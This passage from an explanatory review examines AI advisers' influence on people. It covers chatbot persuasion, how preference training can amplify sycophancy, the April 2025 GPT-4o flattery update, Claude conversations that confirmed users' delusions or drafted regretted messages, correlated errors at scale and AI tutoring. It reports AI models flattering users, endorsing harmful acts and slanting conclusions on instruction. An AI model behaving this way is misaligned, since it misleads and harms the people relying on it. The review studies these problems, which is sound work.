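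Mercier accepts that repeated personal conversations can change minds. He told 80,000 Hours that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each of them. Mercier said he could not see how anyone would do that on a large scale, but ChatGPT already holds individual conversations on that scale.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to this situation. Before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account of it and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, about five times the covert effect, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Slant seems to have more influence when the conversation is about the subject than when the chatbot slips in a remark about it.

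Sceptics can reply that there was no clear sign that the covert persuasion grew stronger with regular use, even though participants' trust in the chatbot had grown during the first four weeks and few Americans have firm views on basic income. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their views shifted no more. Users also seldom ask for political guidance. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

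This reply is good for politics but weaker for health, law and personal problems, where users want a recommendation and may spend the whole conversation on it. Mercier argues that people check more carefully when the stakes are high, and many users do take AI health advice to a doctor. But his theory also predicts that people will follow a source they see as competent and as having no reason to deceive them. If they see their AI adviser that way, the theory gives no reason to expect its influence to be small.

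## The view that systems trained to please give bad advice

Some critics think that training models on what users and raters like gives AI advisers something close to a reason to mislead people. People like to hear that they are right, so a model can score well by agreeing with them. The critics consider this sycophancy more dangerous than ignorance, because more capable models should make fewer factual mistakes but may get better at telling people what they want to hear.

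### How training can amplify a slight preference

Suppose a tenant tells an AI adviser that he will stop paying rent until his landlord mends the boiler, and asks whether he is within his rights. One possible reply praises him for standing up for himself. Another warns that the landlord may be able to evict him, and suggests reporting the boiler to the council first. Preference training uses people's choices between such replies to change the model:

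1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A human rater picks the better one.
3. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely raters are to choose the higher-scoring reply.
4. The developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for changing it too much.

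Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the last step does to a small bias among raters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this method.) In an idealised case with two possible replies, the result is:

new odds of the flattering reply = old odds × e^(pressure × score gap)

"Pressure" is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If raters choose the flattering reply 55 times in 100, the standard scoring method sets the gap between the two replies' scores at about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. The table uses invented pressures to show how often the model would then flatter the tenant.

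| Training pressure | Model that flattered 50% of the time before | Model that flattered 20% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% |

Training amplifies a preference for honesty in the same way. If 55 of 100 raters had chosen the warning, a model that initially flattered the tenant 50% of the time would do so only 12% of the time at a pressure of 10.

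Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one, generating more replies made agreement more common on these questions and rarer on the others. The reward models therefore usually scored corrections higher, but these questions had known answers, and raters have much less to check a reply against when a user asks whether to leave a husband.

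Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up button.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with copies available from each main stage of training. They measured how often each copy agreed with the user's opinions, flattered someone who wanted personal advice, or dropped a correct answer when the user objected. After pre-training and training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only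 four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On personal advice, most of the increase came with the training on example answers, which raised OLMo 3's score from 53% to 84%.

If this holds for larger models, "trained to please" poorly describes the cause, but developers are still responsible because they choose the example answers. It may not hold, because the three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and learned mostly from public datasets. They are weak evidence of what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own users.

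### Flattery in personal disputes

The best-known evidence on how flattery affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). The researchers first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

The researchers report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over three sets of messages. In the first set, general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at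 fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In the third set, users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, after support than after disapproval.

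| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

When participants wrote to the other person, only 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had met disapproval. Yet participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same adviser again. They often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

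One of the experiments counts against the sceptics' expectation that people discount sources they distrust. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but its flattery affected them just as much.

The experiments included neither a neutral reply nor a group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. The researchers found in practice that people often took neutral replies as support. The experiments also measured mostly intentions, so they don't show how many friendships suffered.

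*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more reassuring. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. About 62% of the considerations the chatbots raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move them further apart.

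The chatbots apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh their slant. On tasks with a correct answer, they improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. When the researchers instructed them to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the two sides no longer moved measurably closer. The added sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make people more extreme.

A chatbot can have all the information a user needs about investing, but in a quarrel it gets only one side's account. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

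### The commercial incentive

Critics doubt that companies will fix sycophancy, because customers like it. A company that sells subscriptions needs people to renew them, and one that sells advertising earns more when people come back often. Neither earns anything when a user follows unwelcome advice, such as to apologise to his sister. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and call for regulators to require tests for it before systems are released.

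Some evidence suggests that demand for flattery has a limit. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also links sycophancy to lower trust and lower ratings of information quality.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. People may prefer support to disapproval but not want more support than chatbots already give. Commercial pressure would then keep flattery near its present level, and a company that cut flattery sharply might still lose customers.

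### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update showed how these pressures can combine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

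OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

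The checks before release also depended heavily on what users liked. The update did well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

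The episode supports the critics' account of the incentives, because user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. It also shows that a company can notice crude flattery and remove it within days. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Distorted judgement in 1.5 million Claude conversations

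The most detailed figures on ordinary use come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by two researchers at Anthropic and two from outside the company. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models sorted and summarised the conversations so that no researcher had to read an individual user's chats.

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could distort a person's judgement. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, it may distort the user's view of reality. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace the user's own values. If Claude writes an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, the user may do something they would not otherwise have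 done and later regret it.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential for distortion | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The middle column counts conversations that could have led to serious distortion, whether or not they did. A severe case for beliefs is one in which Claude confirmed a delusion. A severe case for actions is one in which the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. The last column also includes moderate cases, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe one. About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that the distortion had happened. For actions, it was about one in fifty.

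Those signs were remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", or regret over a message that Claude had drafted. They probably miss many cases, since people who regret sending a message may not return to tell the chatbot. But such remarks do not prove harm. The automated ratings were also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels.

The risk was highest in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. A chatbot that people use less for programming could therefore have a higher overall rate. Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at Claude's rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with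 severe potential to distort beliefs.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with them sycophantically, and rarely by making things up. In some severe cases, users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote out romantic messages in full and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to it. Distortion was more likely when users were in distress or had become emotionally attached to Claude.

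The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but they cannot fully explain a rise that took several months. Personal subjects became more common in the sample, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. They may also have sent fewer complaints as the models made fewer basic mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

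The share of ratings that were thumbs-up was above average for conversations with potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. It fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. It stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Training on these ratings would therefore reward some of the most harmful conversations.

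Anthropic's reward model did not simply repeat this bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out distorting replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. This selection did not make distorting replies much more or less common. On this evidence, preference training does not have to make the problem worse, but it can fail to reduce it.

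### When it is reasonable to defer

A user who asks Claude what to do is not necessarily giving up their judgement. Patients defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not a problem in itself. Someone who writes poor English may be wise to send a landlord Claude's draft of a letter word for word. The high ratings could partly reflect a lasting wish to leave some decisions to others, which would not be a mistake that users later regret.

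Deferring to an adviser makes sense when the adviser knows more and acts in the person's interest. Years of ethical training and professional duties encourage doctors to act in their patients' interest. Critics argue that an AI adviser may know more than the user but be trained in a way that works against the user's interest. The user is unlikely to notice, since flattery and good advice can both be pleasant to read.

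### Whether newer models flatter less

Companies now work directly to reduce sycophancy. Many also train models partly on written principles, which makes the models less dependent on raters' preferences. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though some remains.

Independent measurements from 2026 show no general decline in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

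These results are compatible with progress on the worst behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments in a model's first reply about an economic decision, and a company could stop its model from confirming delusions without changing that count. Researchers also measure sycophancy in different ways. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), some tests measure whether a model repeats a user's opinion, and others measure how quickly it gives way over several turns or how far it protects the user's self-image. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

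Anthropic does not expect reducing flattery to be enough. In many of the conversations that worried its researchers, users had asked Claude to decide for them, and a model that never flatters could still make those decisions.

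## The view that one adviser for very many people is a new kind of influence

Another group of critics argues that an AI adviser could do harm even if it never flattered anyone, because so many people would follow the same advice. A history teacher who gets a fact wrong misleads a few hundred pupils over a career, and another teacher may correct them. If a popular chatbot gets the fact wrong, it may mislead both the pupils and the teachers who would have corrected them.

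AI companies share this concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behaviour that probably affect hundreds of millions of people (reported in Fortune, 2025). *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, warns that Claude nudging people towards its own views could have a far larger effect on society than one person doing the same.

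The argument combines four effects of scale:

1. Rare events become numerous.
2. Errors that used to cancel out no longer do.
3. One update changes everybody's advice at once.
4. Whoever sets the model's behaviour has a reach that no teacher or doctor has.

The case for some of these is much stronger than for others.

### Rare events become numerous

In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Altman spoke of "a few basis points" of people who are close to losing their grip on reality. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. As a rough estimate, if he meant three, and the same share applies to the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week, that would be 360,000 people. If the chatbot made one in a hundred of them worse, it would harm 3,600. At the same rates,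 a family doctor with 2,000 patients would harm 0.006 patients on average, so only about one such doctor in 170 would harm a patient.

The chatbot's scale alone does not make it worse than the doctors. Looking after 1.2 billion people would take 600,000 doctors, who would also harm 3,600 people if they made the same mistake at the same rate. But no single doctor would see enough cases to notice a pattern, while a company could find it in its records and correct the mistake once for everyone. However, the company may struggle to find the mistake before release. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million conversations. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, that failure would happen about 1,200 times.

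Anthropic concludes that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. Most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. A request for step-by-step instructions calls for more caution. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

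These examples concern misuse, but the same reasoning applies to advice. Of 1,000 people who ask whether they can stop taking their antidepressants, some have agreed a plan with a doctor and others mean to stop tonight. A doctor would know which patient was asking, but a model given only the question has to either give a reply that is safe for all of them or ask for more information.

### Errors stop cancelling out

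Suppose a million people each estimate how many days it takes to evict a tenant in their city, and are typically wrong by 10 days. If some guess too high and others too low, for unrelated reasons, their average will be almost exactly right. But if they all got the same wrong idea from the same place, the average will also be wrong by about 10 days.

The mathematics is short. Let *n* be the number of people, *s*² the variance of each person's error (the average squared error, if errors lean neither way overall) and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a contribution from every pair. There are *n* variances of *s*². There are also *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, counting each in both orders, and each contributes *rs*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of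 the average:

variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

A larger crowd shrinks the second term in the last bracket but leaves the first untouched. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so with *s* = 10 and *n* = 1,000,000:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average, in days | Independent people who would do as well |
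|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a million people are together no more accurate than five independent ones.

Ordinary advice-taking could produce that much correlation. Mercier says people give someone else's estimate a weight of about one third. If everyone gives that weight to the same adviser, whose errors are as large as their own but unrelated to them, the correlation comes out at exactly 0.2. The effect on accuracy depends on which errors people shared beforehand:

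| Before the advice | One person's typical error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| People's errors are unrelated | 10 → 7.5 days | 0.01 → 3.3 days |
| People's errors correlate at 0.2, in ways unrelated to the adviser's | 10 → 7.5 days | 4.5 → 4.5 days |
| People's errors correlate at 0.2, and the adviser always leans the same way as the crowd | 10 → 8.7 days | 4.5 → 6.3 days |

The advice makes each person more accurate in all three cases, but in the first and third it makes the crowd less accurate, which nobody would notice from their own experience. The first case is unrealistic because people already read the same news and share the same prejudices. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

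Spiro also tested whether AI models have the same biases as people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had already forecast. Before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters' biases across five subject areas closely resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87), which fits the third case. The models may have picked up these biases from human writing. But the correlation rests on only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in questions resolved after the launch.

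Spiro also did not find that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, people's forecasts later moved in the models' direction, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The later forecasts were from early 2023, only about two months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them.

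Asking a second chatbot may not help much. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging their answers would cut the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Overlapping training text and similar preference training could both explain the correlation. But the correlation probably overstates the models' shared bias, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

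### Where shared mistakes matter

Elections depend on voters' mistakes cancelling out. If some voters mix up the parties' policies on rent, each side may lose about the same number of votes, but if an AI adviser misdescribes one party's policy to everyone who asks, all the mistakes count against that party.

Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury's majority is more reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel of 14 independent members, each right 70% of the time, reaches the right majority verdict about 94% of the time. If all 14 repeated one adviser who was right 70% of the time, the panel would be right 70% of the time too.

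Sharing an adviser also makes agreement less informative. If 14 people judge independently and each is wrong 30% of the time, they will all be wrong together in about one case in 21 million. If they all copy one adviser with the same error rate, they will all be wrong in three cases out of ten. Honest disagreement is normal even among good advisers. According to Sasahara and colleagues, if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the majority in about 61% of cases. Chatbots that almost never disagree on hard questions may therefore be repeating the same mistake. The researchers cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as if they were independent.

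A market price also combines many people's estimates, so a shared mistake can push it up or down. Markets have some protection because anyone who spots the mistake can profit by betting against it. That protection weakens if most traders consult the same few models.

In medicine, each patient makes a separate decision and nobody averages the results. Suppose a million patients ask a question that an adviser has a 1% chance of getting wrong. If they ask independent doctors, about 10,000 will get a wrong answer. If one model gives them all the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none will be misled and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of wrong answers is the same, but a health service that can cope with 10,000 mistakes may not cope with a million. A mistake is also harder to recognise when every patient gets the same treatment, because doctors learn that a treatment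 fails partly by comparing patients who had it with patients who did not.

Correlated judgements are harmless when the shared advice is right, as when a million people with crushing chest pain all call an ambulance. Even imperfect advice can be worth sharing. If everyone copied an adviser whose estimates of eviction dates were typically wrong by one day, their errors would correlate perfectly, but each person would be wrong by one day instead of ten. A tenant planning his own move should prefer that adviser to a crowd whose estimates are right only on average.

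### Algorithmic monoculture

The fear of a shared source of error is based on an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do damage even when nothing unusual goes wrong.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human assessor or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own assessor would give it an independent ranking. Under fairly general conditions, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average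 than the second choice on that list.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two competing firms can both hire worse people by using the same algorithm than by relying on human judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate. For any level of human accuracy, there is an algorithm like this that each firm does best to use, whatever its rival does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

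The theorem assumes that people compete for the same things, as job applicants do when a chatbot recommends the same vacancy to all of them, so it fits some kinds of advice better than others. Two tenants who get the same correct answer about an eviction notice are not competing with each other. Even when both firms use the same algorithm, it outperforms the human assessors if it is accurate enough. In a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit to the possible loss and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

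### Updates and the people who decide them

All copies of a model are identical, so an update changes everybody's advice at once. Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), that every server running the same version of Claude loaded the same frozen file. Doctors, by contrast, take up new guidelines at different speeds, and some ignore them. This delays good advice, but it limits the damage from bad advice and leaves patients on the old treatment for comparison. A company can get some of the same protection by releasing an update to a small share of users first. It can also withdraw a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Nobody can withdraw a printed textbook that quickly, but withdrawing an update does not undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

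Control over the instructions may matter even more than control over the file. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each system did the analysis 20 times, using data that 73 human teams had already studied. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models. Repeated runs of the same AI system therefore do not always use the same methods. Telling the systems that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their overall conclusions.

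However, when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, though its numerical estimates hardly changed. Most people who ask an AI adviser a question see only the conclusion, so they would be unlikely to notice a similar instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly to avoid making people's views more alike, but the company can change that rule.

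Altman worries more about influence that nobody intends. He told Cowen that if the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world, the model might "subtly" convince people of something. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

Cowen's experience is evidence against large shifts in individual beliefs, but even small shifts can push many people's errors in the same direction. If the million people estimating evictions gave the adviser a weight of only 5%, their average would be wrong by half a day, 50 times as much as without the advice. But half a day is trivial when each person is wrong by almost ten days. A small influence on very many people matters mainly when a decision is close, as in a tight election.

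### Belief offloading and gradual disempowerment

A shared adviser could also change how people come to hold beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. Their three conditions are that the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI system's output, acts on it, and continues to hold it afterwards.

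In one example from Guingrich and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a partner. The chatbot helps with the wording and adds that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of that remark, and later bases decisions about the relationship on the belief that the partner lacks respect. Asking the chatbot only for the arguments on each side, and then deciding alone, would be delegation, not offloading. Guingrich and colleagues add that a minority of users could spread offloaded beliefs to friends who never use a chatbot.

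The paper presents no measurements and leaves the size and direction of the effects as open questions. Its three conditions also fail to distinguish AI from a good teacher, who may give a pupil an idea the pupil would never have had and will keep for life. The paper distinguishes AI systems on the grounds that they generate and frame claims instead of passing on beliefs held elsewhere, but teachers frame claims too. The stronger contrast with AI is that millions of pupils learn from many different teachers rather than from one.

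*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the argument furthest. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. Ideas that badly harm their believers have therefore tended to die out with the communities that held them. If AI systems do more of the creating, choosing and spreading of ideas, this limit on harmful ideas weakens. Changes in culture, the economy and government could then reinforce one another until people had permanently lost control.

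Kulveit and colleagues describe AI companions, mentors and therapists that offer unlimited patience, which most people cannot easily get from other people. They think a world full of such advisers would not obviously be bad in itself, but that people would be less able to steer their own culture. They also expect society to need time to learn the new risks, as it did with spam and social media.

This is a forecast about much more capable and independent systems, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Today's AI advisers still depend on people believing them. If a chatbot recommends a foolish diet, the advice has no effect unless people follow it, and those who feel ill can stop. The forecast becomes more plausible as AI systems increasingly write for and talk to one another.

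### Textbooks, broadcasters and search engines

Mass influence is much older than AI. A national textbook can teach a generation the same mistake, a broadcaster can reach a whole country in an evening, and a change to a search engine can redirect millions of people overnight. All four effects of scale apply to these media to some degree, so the claim that AI advisers are a new kind of influence depends on what else is different about them.

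The most important difference is that a chatbot's advice is private. Rival historians can read a bad textbook, and viewers can complain about a programme they all saw, but usually nobody else sees what a chatbot tells one person. Other people may not want to see it, either. Cowen told Altman that other people's ChatGPT answers bore him, and Altman agreed. Search results are also private, but the pages they lead to are public. Researchers can learn some of what a chatbot tells people by sending it the same questions, though they cannot easily reproduce months of conversation and stored memory.

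AI advisers differ fairly strongly from textbooks and broadcasters in the breadth of subjects they cover. A model's tendency to agree can affect its advice on medicine, debt and divorce, whereas a chemistry book's influence is mostly confined to chemistry. Search engines cover as many subjects, but they traditionally listed sources that might contradict one another. AI-generated summaries are making search engines more like AI advisers in this respect.

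Guingrich and colleagues emphasise personal, conversational replies most. A reader has to work out how a general article applies to her, while an AI adviser can tell her directly and answer her objections. The evidence that this makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In the tuition-fee experiments, an earlier Claude model was only as persuasive as a person on video, but newer models were more persuasive. Personal replies may also reduce correlated error, because people who describe different circumstances get different answers.

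Trust is the weakest of the differences. In the Oxford survey, people trusted chatbots on health less than they trusted online search, though more than newspapers and television. Altman, however, says users consistently name ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, and argues that Google's advertising gives people a reason to doubt its results.

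## Do students learn more with AI tutors?

The four views are easiest to test in education, because students can sit an exam without the AI adviser. A pupil stuck on a quadratic equation can ask the AI to explain the method or to solve the equation for her. Her homework will be correct either way, but if the AI solved the equation, she may get a similar question wrong in the exam. Optimists are mostly thinking of students who ask for explanations. Critics who think that models learn to please would expect students to ask for answers and get them.

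### Why effort builds memory

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool, as when a pupil does long division on a calculator. This usually does little harm, because the pupil still has to decide what to divide by what and whether the result makes sense. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, contrast offloading with "cognitive surrender", in which a student pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies back the answer. That student never chooses a method, checks a step or tries to recall last week's lesson, which would make it easier to recall again.

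However, effort doesn't help a student who has no idea how to begin. Tutors have to give enough help to keep students from getting stuck, but not so much that it replaces the thinking they need to do. Education researchers call this the assistance dilemma. An AI tutor could therefore help or harm learning, depending on how much of the thinking it leaves to the student.

AI help can harm people's unaided performance within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems and gave some of the participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. In the second experiment, which had 585 participants after exclusions, people who had used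 AI solved 71% of these problems and the control group solved 77%, a gap of 0.20 SD.

The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored about equally on an easy test at the start. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had less reason to persist than a student preparing for an exam.

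### Gains when AI explains

*StudentBench*, a GRE tutoring trial, is the most direct comparison of AI and human teaching. Northcutt and colleagues analysed results from 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23. Each took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or watched educational videos on unrelated subjects. Everyone then took a second test without help.

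Students with an AI tutor raised their scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group did. That is one and a half to two extra correct answers, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations of gains. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors.

A small study can miss a large difference between two kinds of tutoring, so finding only a small difference does not prove that they are equally good. Northcutt and colleagues therefore decided to call the tutors equivalent only if the whole plausible range for the difference (a 90% confidence interval) fell within a margin of 0.25 SD, or 4.09 points. The AI tutors met this test, with a range from 2.18 points worse than human tutors to 1.03 points better. The margin was generous, since 4.09 points is about 60% of the benefit that human tutors provided. The range is more informative than the test result, because even at its lower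 end the AI tutors would still have delivered about two thirds of the human benefit.

Results were weaker for verbal reasoning. AI tutoring still beat no tutoring, by 5.47 points compared with 6.86 in maths, but the researchers could not establish that it was equivalent to human tutoring. Students with human tutors gained more on average in all three verbal areas. People may be better at teaching vocabulary and reading, or the study may have had too few verbal sessions to tell.

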